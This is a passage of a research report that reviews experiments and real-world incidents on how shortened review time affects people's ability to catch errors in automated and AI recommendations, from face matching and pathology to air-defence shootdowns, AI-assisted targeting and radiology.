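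*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether higher stakes would get people to use their time. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease in cartoon creatures from pictures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on accuracy. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the required accuracy was higher. The analysis covered 52 people, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes.

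People with raised stakes took longer over each diagnosis than people with low stakes, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. The difference in accepting wrong advice was statistically significant but modest (a rank correlation of 0.27). People with raised stakes also stuck less often with answers that had been right before they saw wrong advice (a median of 33%, compared with 42% for low stakes), though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller.

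Johnson also found that when stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to stick with a right answer against wrong advice. One standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds, though the 95% interval ran from almost no effect to a sevenfold increase. Raising the stakes cut that multiplier by about two-thirds (interval 22% to 87%), to about 1, so extra time then made almost no difference. Johnson says people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but that claim is stronger than these estimates support.

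Haduong and Smith's results are also mixed. In another condition, people lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. They spent about as long on each review as before, around 30 seconds. The penalty's effect on how well they used the AI's advice varied with the kind of explanation they saw.

Neither experiment shows that extra time does harm, because people chose how long to spend. They may have spent longest on the cases that confused them most, where an AI's answer is especially tempting. An experimenter has to set and vary the review time to separate its effect from that of the case's difficulty.

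## What do experiments find when review time is cut?

To measure the effect of less review time, experimenters have to set the time limit themselves and give people similar cases under each limit. Few have done this while also showing people an automated recommendation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher did so in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

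Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Passport officers do this every day, but people get 20% to 30% of standard test pairs wrong when they don't know the faces. Each participant saw 78 pairs, a third for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. They gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again. There was no time limit on answering. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this in the instructions.

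With the system's help, people were right on 77.6% of pairs at two seconds, 79.3% at five and 79.8% at ten. The help improved accuracy most at the shortest viewing time, but even at ten seconds people scored far below the 92.3% they would have reached by copying every one of the system's verdicts.

The system made only two errors per person at each viewing time. Seeing its verdict on those pairs reduced people's accuracy, compared with their first answers, by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Hua and colleagues had predicted a larger fall under more time pressure, but the differences between viewing times were not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With so few errors, the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces gave the same pattern, also without significant effects.

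That test measures whether hurry makes people more likely to give up a right answer. An employer would care more about how many of the system's errors get through, and that result is clearer. Averaged over first and final answers, people's accuracy on cases the system got wrong fell significantly as viewing time got shorter. With two seconds to look, people had fewer right first answers than with ten and gave up a larger share of them, so more of the system's errors ended up in their final answers.

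People also changed their answers more often after two seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after ten (14.8%). Their first answers were worse at two seconds, so they disagreed with the machine more often. They don't seem to have deferred to it more readily, because a rough estimate from the published counts is that people switched to the machine's answer in about half of all disagreements, whatever the viewing time.

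This report's own calculation from the same counts gives a rough idea of how informative people's agreement was. Over the whole experiment, people rejected about 27% of the system's wrong verdicts and 17% of its right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3. About 6.9% of the verdicts they accepted were wrong, compared with 7.7% of all verdicts, so an employer could learn almost nothing from their agreement.

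One reason is that the system's errors fell on pairs that people also found hard. Hua and colleagues placed the errors on pairs that were close to the borderline for a real face recognition program. Before seeing any verdict, people were right on roughly 44% of these pairs and 67% of the others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer, people were right at first on 74% of the pairs where the AI was wrong. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time, compared with about 60% in Hua and colleagues' experiment. Easier pairs may explain much of the difference, since people in the timed experiment rarely switched to a wrong verdict when they felt sure of their first answer.

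### Does accuracy grow with the square root of time?

The first answers, which people gave before they saw the verdict, can also test the square-root law, under which sensitivity doubles when a person has four times as long. Hua and colleagues didn't fit such a model, so the calculations here are this report's own. Their averages imply that these first answers were right on 62.8% of pairs at two seconds, 65.5% at five and 67.6% at ten.

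Fitting the law to the two-second result gives A/c = 0.23, which happens to be close to the invented reviewer's 0.25. With this value, the law predicts far more improvement than people showed. The table compares the law with two alternatives, each fitted to the results at two and ten seconds.

| Viewing time | Measured accuracy | Square-root law | Law with a ceiling | Law with extra evidence from memory |
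|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 62.8% (fitted) | 62.8% (fitted) | 62.8% (fitted) |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 69.7% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 76.7% | 67.6% (fitted) | 67.6% (fitted) |
| 60 seconds | not tested | 96.3% | 69.5% | 82.1% |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap at ten seconds. If the true accuracy at two seconds were two points lower, the law would still predict 73% at ten seconds. Allowing for non-decision time widens the gap. If people spent one second of each viewing taking in the photographs, the prediction for ten seconds would rise to 84%.

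A ceiling on accuracy could explain the gap. Two photographs of the same person taken years apart may look like different people no matter how long someone studies them. If the drift rate (the speed at which evidence accumulates) varies between pairs in this way, the fitted ceiling is 70% accuracy, and people were already close to it after ten seconds.

People had unlimited time to answer, so they could also have kept thinking after the photographs vanished. If they gathered about six more seconds' worth of evidence from memory at every viewing time, the two-second condition would amount to eight seconds and the ten-second condition to sixteen, which would shrink the relative difference between them. But six seconds' worth seems like a lot to get from the memory of a face seen for two seconds.

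Some participants may have stopped looking early. People in earlier studies took five or six seconds to answer with no time limit. If participants stopped at six seconds, the law's prediction for the ten-second condition would fall to about 71%, which is still too high. Stopping early also can't explain the shortfall at five seconds.

Both alternatives in the table fit well, but each has two adjustable parameters fitted to only three measurements. A test with 60-second viewings would distinguish between them. For now a ceiling seems more likely, partly because of an earlier study that Hua and colleagues describe. Accuracy in that study was about 60% when faces appeared for a fifth of a second and nearly 90% at two seconds, with little or no further gain when there was no time limit.

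### Weapons in luggage

Searching for something is a different task from comparing two things in plain view. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Some participants had five seconds per bag and others had ten. They saw the whole image briefly, then had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. For half the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a weapon.

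People with ten seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, and people with five seconds judged 83.7% correctly. Sensitivity was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, a ratio of 1.43. The square-root law predicts a ratio of 1.41 when time doubles, so at first sight it fits these results very closely.

The match may well be a coincidence. People with the longer limit didn't take twice as long. Their correct answers averaged 4.8 seconds, against 3.2 in the other group, and under the law those times would give a ratio of only 1.22. The process also differs from the one in the model, because a screener who never uncovers the corner with the knife gathers no evidence about it, however carefully they look at the rest.

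The shorter limit increased missed weapons more than false alarms. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 on harmless ones. This may be partly because a bag counted as harmless if the participant didn't answer in time. Hurried participants were also 4.8 points better at finding weapons in the part of the image where most weapons appeared than elsewhere. With ten seconds, the location made no difference. Cutting review time may therefore most reduce a reviewer's ability to catch unusual errors.

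People showed no sign of relying more on the aid when they had less time. They had good reason not to, because they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). In each block of 60 bags, the aid missed only one weapon and raised eight false alarms. With so few misses, the experiment can't show whether hurried screeners are more likely to pass a weapon that an aid has missed.

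### Puzzles with the answer on display

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested people with a much less accurate AI, who therefore had many more bad recommendations to catch. They had to use a list of logical rules to work out the best medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

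In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes each. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that suggested a minute per puzzle, though they could take longer. The table shows the results. A best answer scored 1 and an acceptable one 0.5. The last column gives the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| Help from the AI | Clocks | Average time per puzzle | Average score | Bad recommendations followed |
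|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 86 seconds | 0.66 | – |
| None | yes | 44 seconds | 0.51 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | no | 76 seconds | 0.77 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | yes | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | no | 79 seconds | 0.79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | yes | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |

When the recommendation came with the puzzle, the clocks nearly halved the time people took and made them follow many more bad recommendations (p = 0.008). Their average score hardly fell, because following the AI also prevented some of their own mistakes. A manager who tracked only the score would have seen almost no harm from the time pressure. The 59% overstates the harm, since half of the recommendations it covers were for acceptable medicines.

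The smaller experiment found no significant rise. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks, and those who saw the recommendation first followed 51% of bad ones without clocks and 56% with them (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a clock kept up the faster pace after it was removed. This made the two kinds of block more alike and could have hidden an effect. It also suggests that people may not return to careful checking immediately when they are given more time again.

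### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of the participants described so far were novices. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

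In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a bar counted down ten seconds for half the images in each round. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With it, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates under the countdown, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure.

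Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of harmful advice by treating an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone also got it wrong. Of these cases, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it.

The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 points against 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes this kind of overreliance more severe, but the evidence is weak because errors varied so widely within each group of 19 that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

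The two-week gap is also a problem because pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same pathologist may well give a different figure on another day. Without a second round of unaided estimates, nobody can tell how many of the 38 changes the AI caused. The same is true of the 29 cases in which an expert moved from the wrong side of the line to the right one.

Later analyses of the same data suggest that experts relied more on the AI's advice when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treated each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier figure and the AI's. The AI's weight rose under the countdown, though the expert's own figure still counted for slightly more. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues had expected hurried experts to favour an AI that shared their mistakes. Instead, experts' acceptance of the AI's advice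 became somewhat less closely linked to whether it agreed with their earlier figure (0.56 with the countdown and 0.65 without). The hurried experts seem to have moved further towards the AI, with less regard to what they had thought before, which would make them a less independent check on it.

### When people set their own pace

Other experiments measure review time without limiting it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people steered a ship on a screen to discover which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. They could make between 5 and 35 moves before answering. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. The aid was right 87% of the time overall.

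In earlier experiments, unaided people identified the ship and its behaviour about half the time. With the aid, participants did so 75% of the time and used an average of 16 moves instead of 20. They followed the aid 71% of the time when it highlighted the wrong ship, and 87% of the time overall. This implies that about 10.6% of the highlights they accepted were wrong, compared with 13% of all highlights, so their agreement was only slight evidence that a highlight was right.

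People who made more moves were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47 over all trials and 0.37 when they had the aid). This may be because careful people both take longer and reason better. In simulations, the aid's own accuracy also rose with each move and levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves, so participants who stopped early probably received worse advice.

How people use extra time also matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language-model explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, mainly when those predictions were wrong. People took longest with the most persuasive explanations, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. They presumably spent much of the extra time reading the argument for the AI's answer rather than checking the answer.

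A better display can shorten a review without making it less accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for checking an AI agent's work. It shows what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. That confidence could be a drawback if it leads reviewers to trust checks that are no more accurate than before.

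### Ten or thirty minutes with a language model

Few experiments have both set a time limit and offered help from a language model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played members of a city council. They read seven documents and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with the water contamination it had caused in return for an end to lawsuits. They had either 10 minutes, which felt rushed, or 30. A chatbot with all the documents was available to some people from the start, to others only in the last third of the time, and to the rest not at all.

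When people had ten minutes, their essays scored 3.8 points on average if they had the chatbot for the first third of the time, 3.5 if they had it throughout and 2.75 if they didn't have it. With thirty minutes the order reversed, and people who began without the chatbot tended to write better essays. Those who worked without the chatbot also remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start.

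The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone, but only modestly improved the essays of people who began with the chatbot. More review time may therefore do little for a reviewer who starts from an AI's summary. This is an inference, because participants were writing essays rather than approving recommendations. Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so their experiment doesn't show whether people with more time would have caught its mistakes.

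### More agreement, and perhaps more errors

In experiments that varied the time limit, people with less time did worse on their own at matching faces, solving puzzles, estimating tumour cells and finding weapons in luggage. They also agreed with the AI more often in all of these tasks except the luggage one, where the AI was less accurate than they were. Some of this extra agreement is reasonable, since reviewers with less time have less evidence of their own. Even with less time, the people matching faces still overruled a good system far too often.

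The experiments disagree on whether people accept more of the AI's errors when they have less time, partly because they count different things. The pathology study counted cases in which an expert had the right answer but then followed the AI into a mistake, and the main test in the face-matching study also looked at right answers that people gave up. Neither found a significant effect of time pressure. Counting only abandoned answers misses many of the errors that time pressure can cause, because people who never had time to work out the right answer can't abandon it. Swaroop and colleagues counted every bad recommendation that people followed, and found a large increase in one experiment and no significant increase in the other. When Hua and colleagues looked at overall accuracy on cases the system got wrong, they found that it fell with shorter viewing.

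The effect also depends on which part of the review gets shorter. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance. Most reviewers see the recommendation from the start, so for them accepting it is the quick option.

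These questions are hard to settle with accurate AI systems because they produce few errors to study. Suppose hurry lowers the catch rate from 35% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, an experimenter would need about 330 judgements of wrong recommendations at each time limit, even if the judgements were independent. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that means about 6,600 cases at each limit. Making the AI less accurate, as Swaroop and colleagues did, reduces the number of cases needed but gives people good reason to trust the AI less.

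## What do air-defence crews, military targeting staff, pilots and drivers show about decisions made in seconds?

The time that air-defence crews, pilots and drivers have to decide depends on how fast something is approaching, and their mistakes can kill people. The stakes are much lower for participants in laboratory experiments, where researchers set the deadline. Investigators have reconstructed some real-world decisions in detail, though mostly the ones that went wrong.

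### One minute at a Patriot battery

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots down those identified as threats. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. They fired and destroyed what was actually a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both people on board.

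According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the air-defence crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure its own crew didn't know about. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, and the descending jet met them.

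The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They also lacked the codes for a second kind of identification query, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Studying the same symbol for the whole minute would probably not have helped.

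Waiting might have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, the crew could have died while they waited, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent.

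On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after two batteries misidentified his jet as an incoming Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but that the published summary of the investigation didn't explain the misidentification. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about time pressure than the loss of the Tornado.

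Many of the causes were years old. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes operational tests in which Patriot misclassified what it tracked. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and crews didn't learn about it in training, which consisted largely of rote drills. Users kept believing that the system wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles. In terms of the earlier calculations, crews assumed far too low an error rate, which made quick approval look sensible.

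### How often did Patriot crews get it right?

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, but the rate is far lower when measured against every chance the system had to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, estimated that there were possibly millions of such chances, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were deployed.

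Even a very reliable classifier produces a high share of false warnings under those conditions. For example, a computer that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have given about nine false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so crews who fired on every warning would have been wrong about half the time.

Neither figure gives the crews' catch rate, because that also depends on how often they saw a false warning and held their fire. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, describes operators seeing missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. If crews fired on two false warnings, they caught 90% of the errors if they saw 20 such warnings, but only half if they saw four. The official inquiries concentrated on the two false warnings that ended in deaths.

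The board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavier bombardment than the nine ballistic missiles that came in 30 days, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control would have helped the Tornado only if the operators had also had better information.

### Correct data, wrong picture

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

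The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an F-14 fighter. The reason for their errors is less certain than what the system measured. The investigation could only suggest that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the data without realising.

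The captain had almost four times as long as the Patriot crew, but the reports he relied on were wrong. He needed somebody to read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, and see whether it had gone up. That would have helped him much more than extra time to weigh the reports he already had.

In December 2024, another US cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification system had been failing intermittently, and the people on duty didn't know it wasn't working. A friendly aircraft that the system had failed to identify therefore looked to them like an enemy missile.

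The two aviators ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg* also fired at a second F/A-18, about a minute behind the first, and narrowly missed. People on the ship had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that he had lost track of the situation and his team couldn't help him recover. The trouble had started before that night, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the ships it was protecting.

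### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, gives the best-known figure for a short review of AI-selected targets, about 20 seconds. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to these sources, early in the war that began in October 2023, officers often spent about that long on a target before authorising a bombing. They used the time to check that the target was male, for instance by listening to a recording of his voice. They knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

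The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies militants and called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems. The two accounts don't conflict on every point, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did.

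If the officers' account is right, the main problem was what the check covered, not that it lasted 20 seconds. That is plenty of time to tell a man's voice from a woman's, but knowing that a target is male gives almost no evidence about whether he belongs to an armed group. Suppose that 10% of the people marked were marked by mistake, that a tenth of those were women, and that everyone correctly marked was a man. A perfect check of sex would then lower the error rate among approved targets from 10% to 9.1%, and listening to the same voice for two minutes wouldn't lower it further.

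The enemy doesn't seem to have forced this pace either. One officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day, and three dozen at 20 seconds each take 12 minutes. The officers had other work, and some targets may have been urgent. Still, the short checks look more like the result of a decision that more checking wasn't worth the effort than of a time limit like the Patriot crew's one minute.

### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

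When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. This software combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, labels possible targets and suggests which weapons to use. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir, which builds the software, would comment on how it performed in the war. Published figures include the number of targets struck but not how long anyone spent reviewing them.

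US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is at least one every 86 seconds. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, or one every three to five minutes. These intervals don't measure how long each review took, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared a target long before the strike.

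What matters more is how many hours of work went into each target. CSIS cites an assessment of military exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. At the first day's pace, 20 people on duty around the clock could spend a total of 29 minutes on each target, while 2,000 could spend 48 hours. (This is an illustration, since the exercises don't show how many people worked on targets in the Iran war.)

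The time for analysis would have fallen much less than those totals suggest. Drew Cukor, who founded the Maven project, recalls that before such software people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, the 48 hours would have contained less than an hour and a half of analysis. If the software did all the collecting, the time for analysis would have fallen to about a third of what it was, while the total time fell to about a hundredth. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but the exercise comparison it cites doesn't include an error rate.

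On the war's first day, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab also killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that had once taken analysts hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The AI's exact role remains unresolved, and the retired general David Petraeus has said only that he believes a human made the final decision.

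A human could have made that decision after a careful review and still been wrong. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record hadn't been adequately updated. A reviewer could have checked the recommendation against the record and found that they matched. To find the error, someone had to look for newer evidence, such as a recent image.

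US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second AI system will catch this kind of error only if it uses more recent data than the first.

An AI system can also be right without telling people what they need to know. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 during which Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, but the detection didn't show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

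### Drivers take the wheel before they understand the road

Researchers can study drivers far more systematically than air-defence crews. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the person does something else, until an alarm signals that they must take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average response time of 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

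Understanding the traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their errors in placing the cars stopped shrinking after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

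An average driver in these experiments would therefore start steering before they could understand the traffic well. The comparison is rough, since a real driver may have glanced at the road before the alarm and keeps watching it while steering. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers also needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

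People given less warning decide faster but worse. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they generally reacted less well.

### Obeying a collision alert at once

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. It assumes they will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, or two and a half if it later reverses the instruction. Pilots train to obey immediately, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

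A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows why. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, and seconds later their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of an approaching Boeing 757 were also descending, following their own TCAS instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

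It makes sense for pilots to obey collision-avoidance instructions because they can find out little for themselves in five seconds, particularly at night or in cloud. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who disobeys may move into the other's path. An unnecessary climb is usually harmless. Engineers also did much of the verification before any pilot had to follow the instructions, by testing them on large numbers of simulated encounters.

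A pilot who always obeys collision-avoidance instructions prevents collisions, even though this compliance fails the test for informative approvals. A fast human response can therefore be valuable without being a form of oversight.

Patriot crews had almost the same training, to react quickly and trust the system, but it was much less justified because an unnecessary missile launch can kill a friendly aircrew, and tests had already shown that the computer misclassified targets. Both cases involve a short deadline, but whether immediate obedience is safe depends on how reliable the system is and what happens when it is wrong.

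Pilots often don't follow TCAS instructions. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, examined radar recordings of responses to climb instructions near Boston. Only 13% of the responses were as prompt and strong as the system's design assumes, and in 24% of cases pilots moved in the opposite direction. Some of them may have been right, since a pilot who can see the other aircraft sometimes has information the system lacks.

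### People who overruled a warning in time

The most famous successful override took place on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov later said he decided within about five minutes, because a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and because he distrusted the system, which was new. His account is the main source for what he was thinking.

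Petrov gathered hardly any of this evidence during those minutes. He already knew what an attack should look like and how far to trust the equipment, which the Patriot crews hadn't learned in training. But his success doesn't show that he could tell true warnings from false ones. Very quick decisions tend to follow a person's initial leaning, and his was towards disbelief. He might have dismissed a real launch of five missiles for the same reasons.

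A correct judgement also has to reach whoever controls the weapon. In 1988, the commander of the frigate *Sides*, near the cruiser *Vincennes*, tracked the same Iranian airliner and judged that it was no threat. He didn't control the cruiser's missiles, and his judgement didn't stop them. The pilot of the second jet that the *Gettysburg* fired on could act on what he saw. With his hand on the ejection handle, he told his colleague to wait one more second and then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. He was right to wait, but the margin was so small that he could easily have been wrong.

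Researchers can't estimate how often people succeed from famous cases. If investigators study only disasters, every reviewer they examine will have approved an error, even if reviewers as a whole catch 99% of errors. Stories about heroes have the opposite bias. Both kinds of case can still help explain why a decision went wrong or right, for example because of a faulty identification system or an officer's knowledge of how attacks begin. But to estimate a catch rate, researchers also need records of ordinary warnings, including those that came to nothing. The Boston radar recordings are closer to such a record than any of the military inquiries, because they include pilots' responses to alerts whether or not an accident followed.

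## What does the record of radiologists, claims reviewers and other high-volume checkers show?

Radiologists and insurance doctors decide thousands of ordinary cases a year, so the evidence about them covers routine work as well as disasters and near misses. Their reviews get shorter when more cases are waiting. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that radiologists' on-call workload rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020, with each examination weighted by how much work it takes. Pay can also shorten reviews. According to *Radiologist burnout*, falling fees have pressured radiologists to do more work to maintain their income.

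### Reading scans at double speed

In a pilot study, researchers timed five radiologists at their normal pace and then gave each two sets of 12 abdominal and pelvic CT scans of similar difficulty. The radiologists read one set at normal speed and the other twice as fast. They made major misses in 10% of cases (6 of 60) at normal speed and 27% (16 of 60) at double speed (p = 0.032).

The size of that rise is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to about 6, and even that assumes the 120 readings were independent, although they came from only five radiologists and 53 scans. Four of the five radiologists did worse at double speed. If speed made no difference, there would still be an almost 20% chance of at least four doing worse.

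The square-root law predicts a smaller rise. For someone who errs in 10% of cases, halving the time should raise the error rate to about 18%, just inside the margin of error around the pilot's 27%.

In another experiment, 14 radiologists reported on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. They raised fewer false alarms under time pressure, but that may only have been because they became more inclined to call images normal. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time but said they couldn't have kept it up.

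Estimates from everyday workloads are no more certain. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the examination rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%, which is far less than in the pilot but within the pilot's interval. It also cites evidence that errors increase significantly when a radiologist reads more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. In a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes for each. A long list both tires and hurries people, so daily totals can't separate the effects of fatigue and time pressure.

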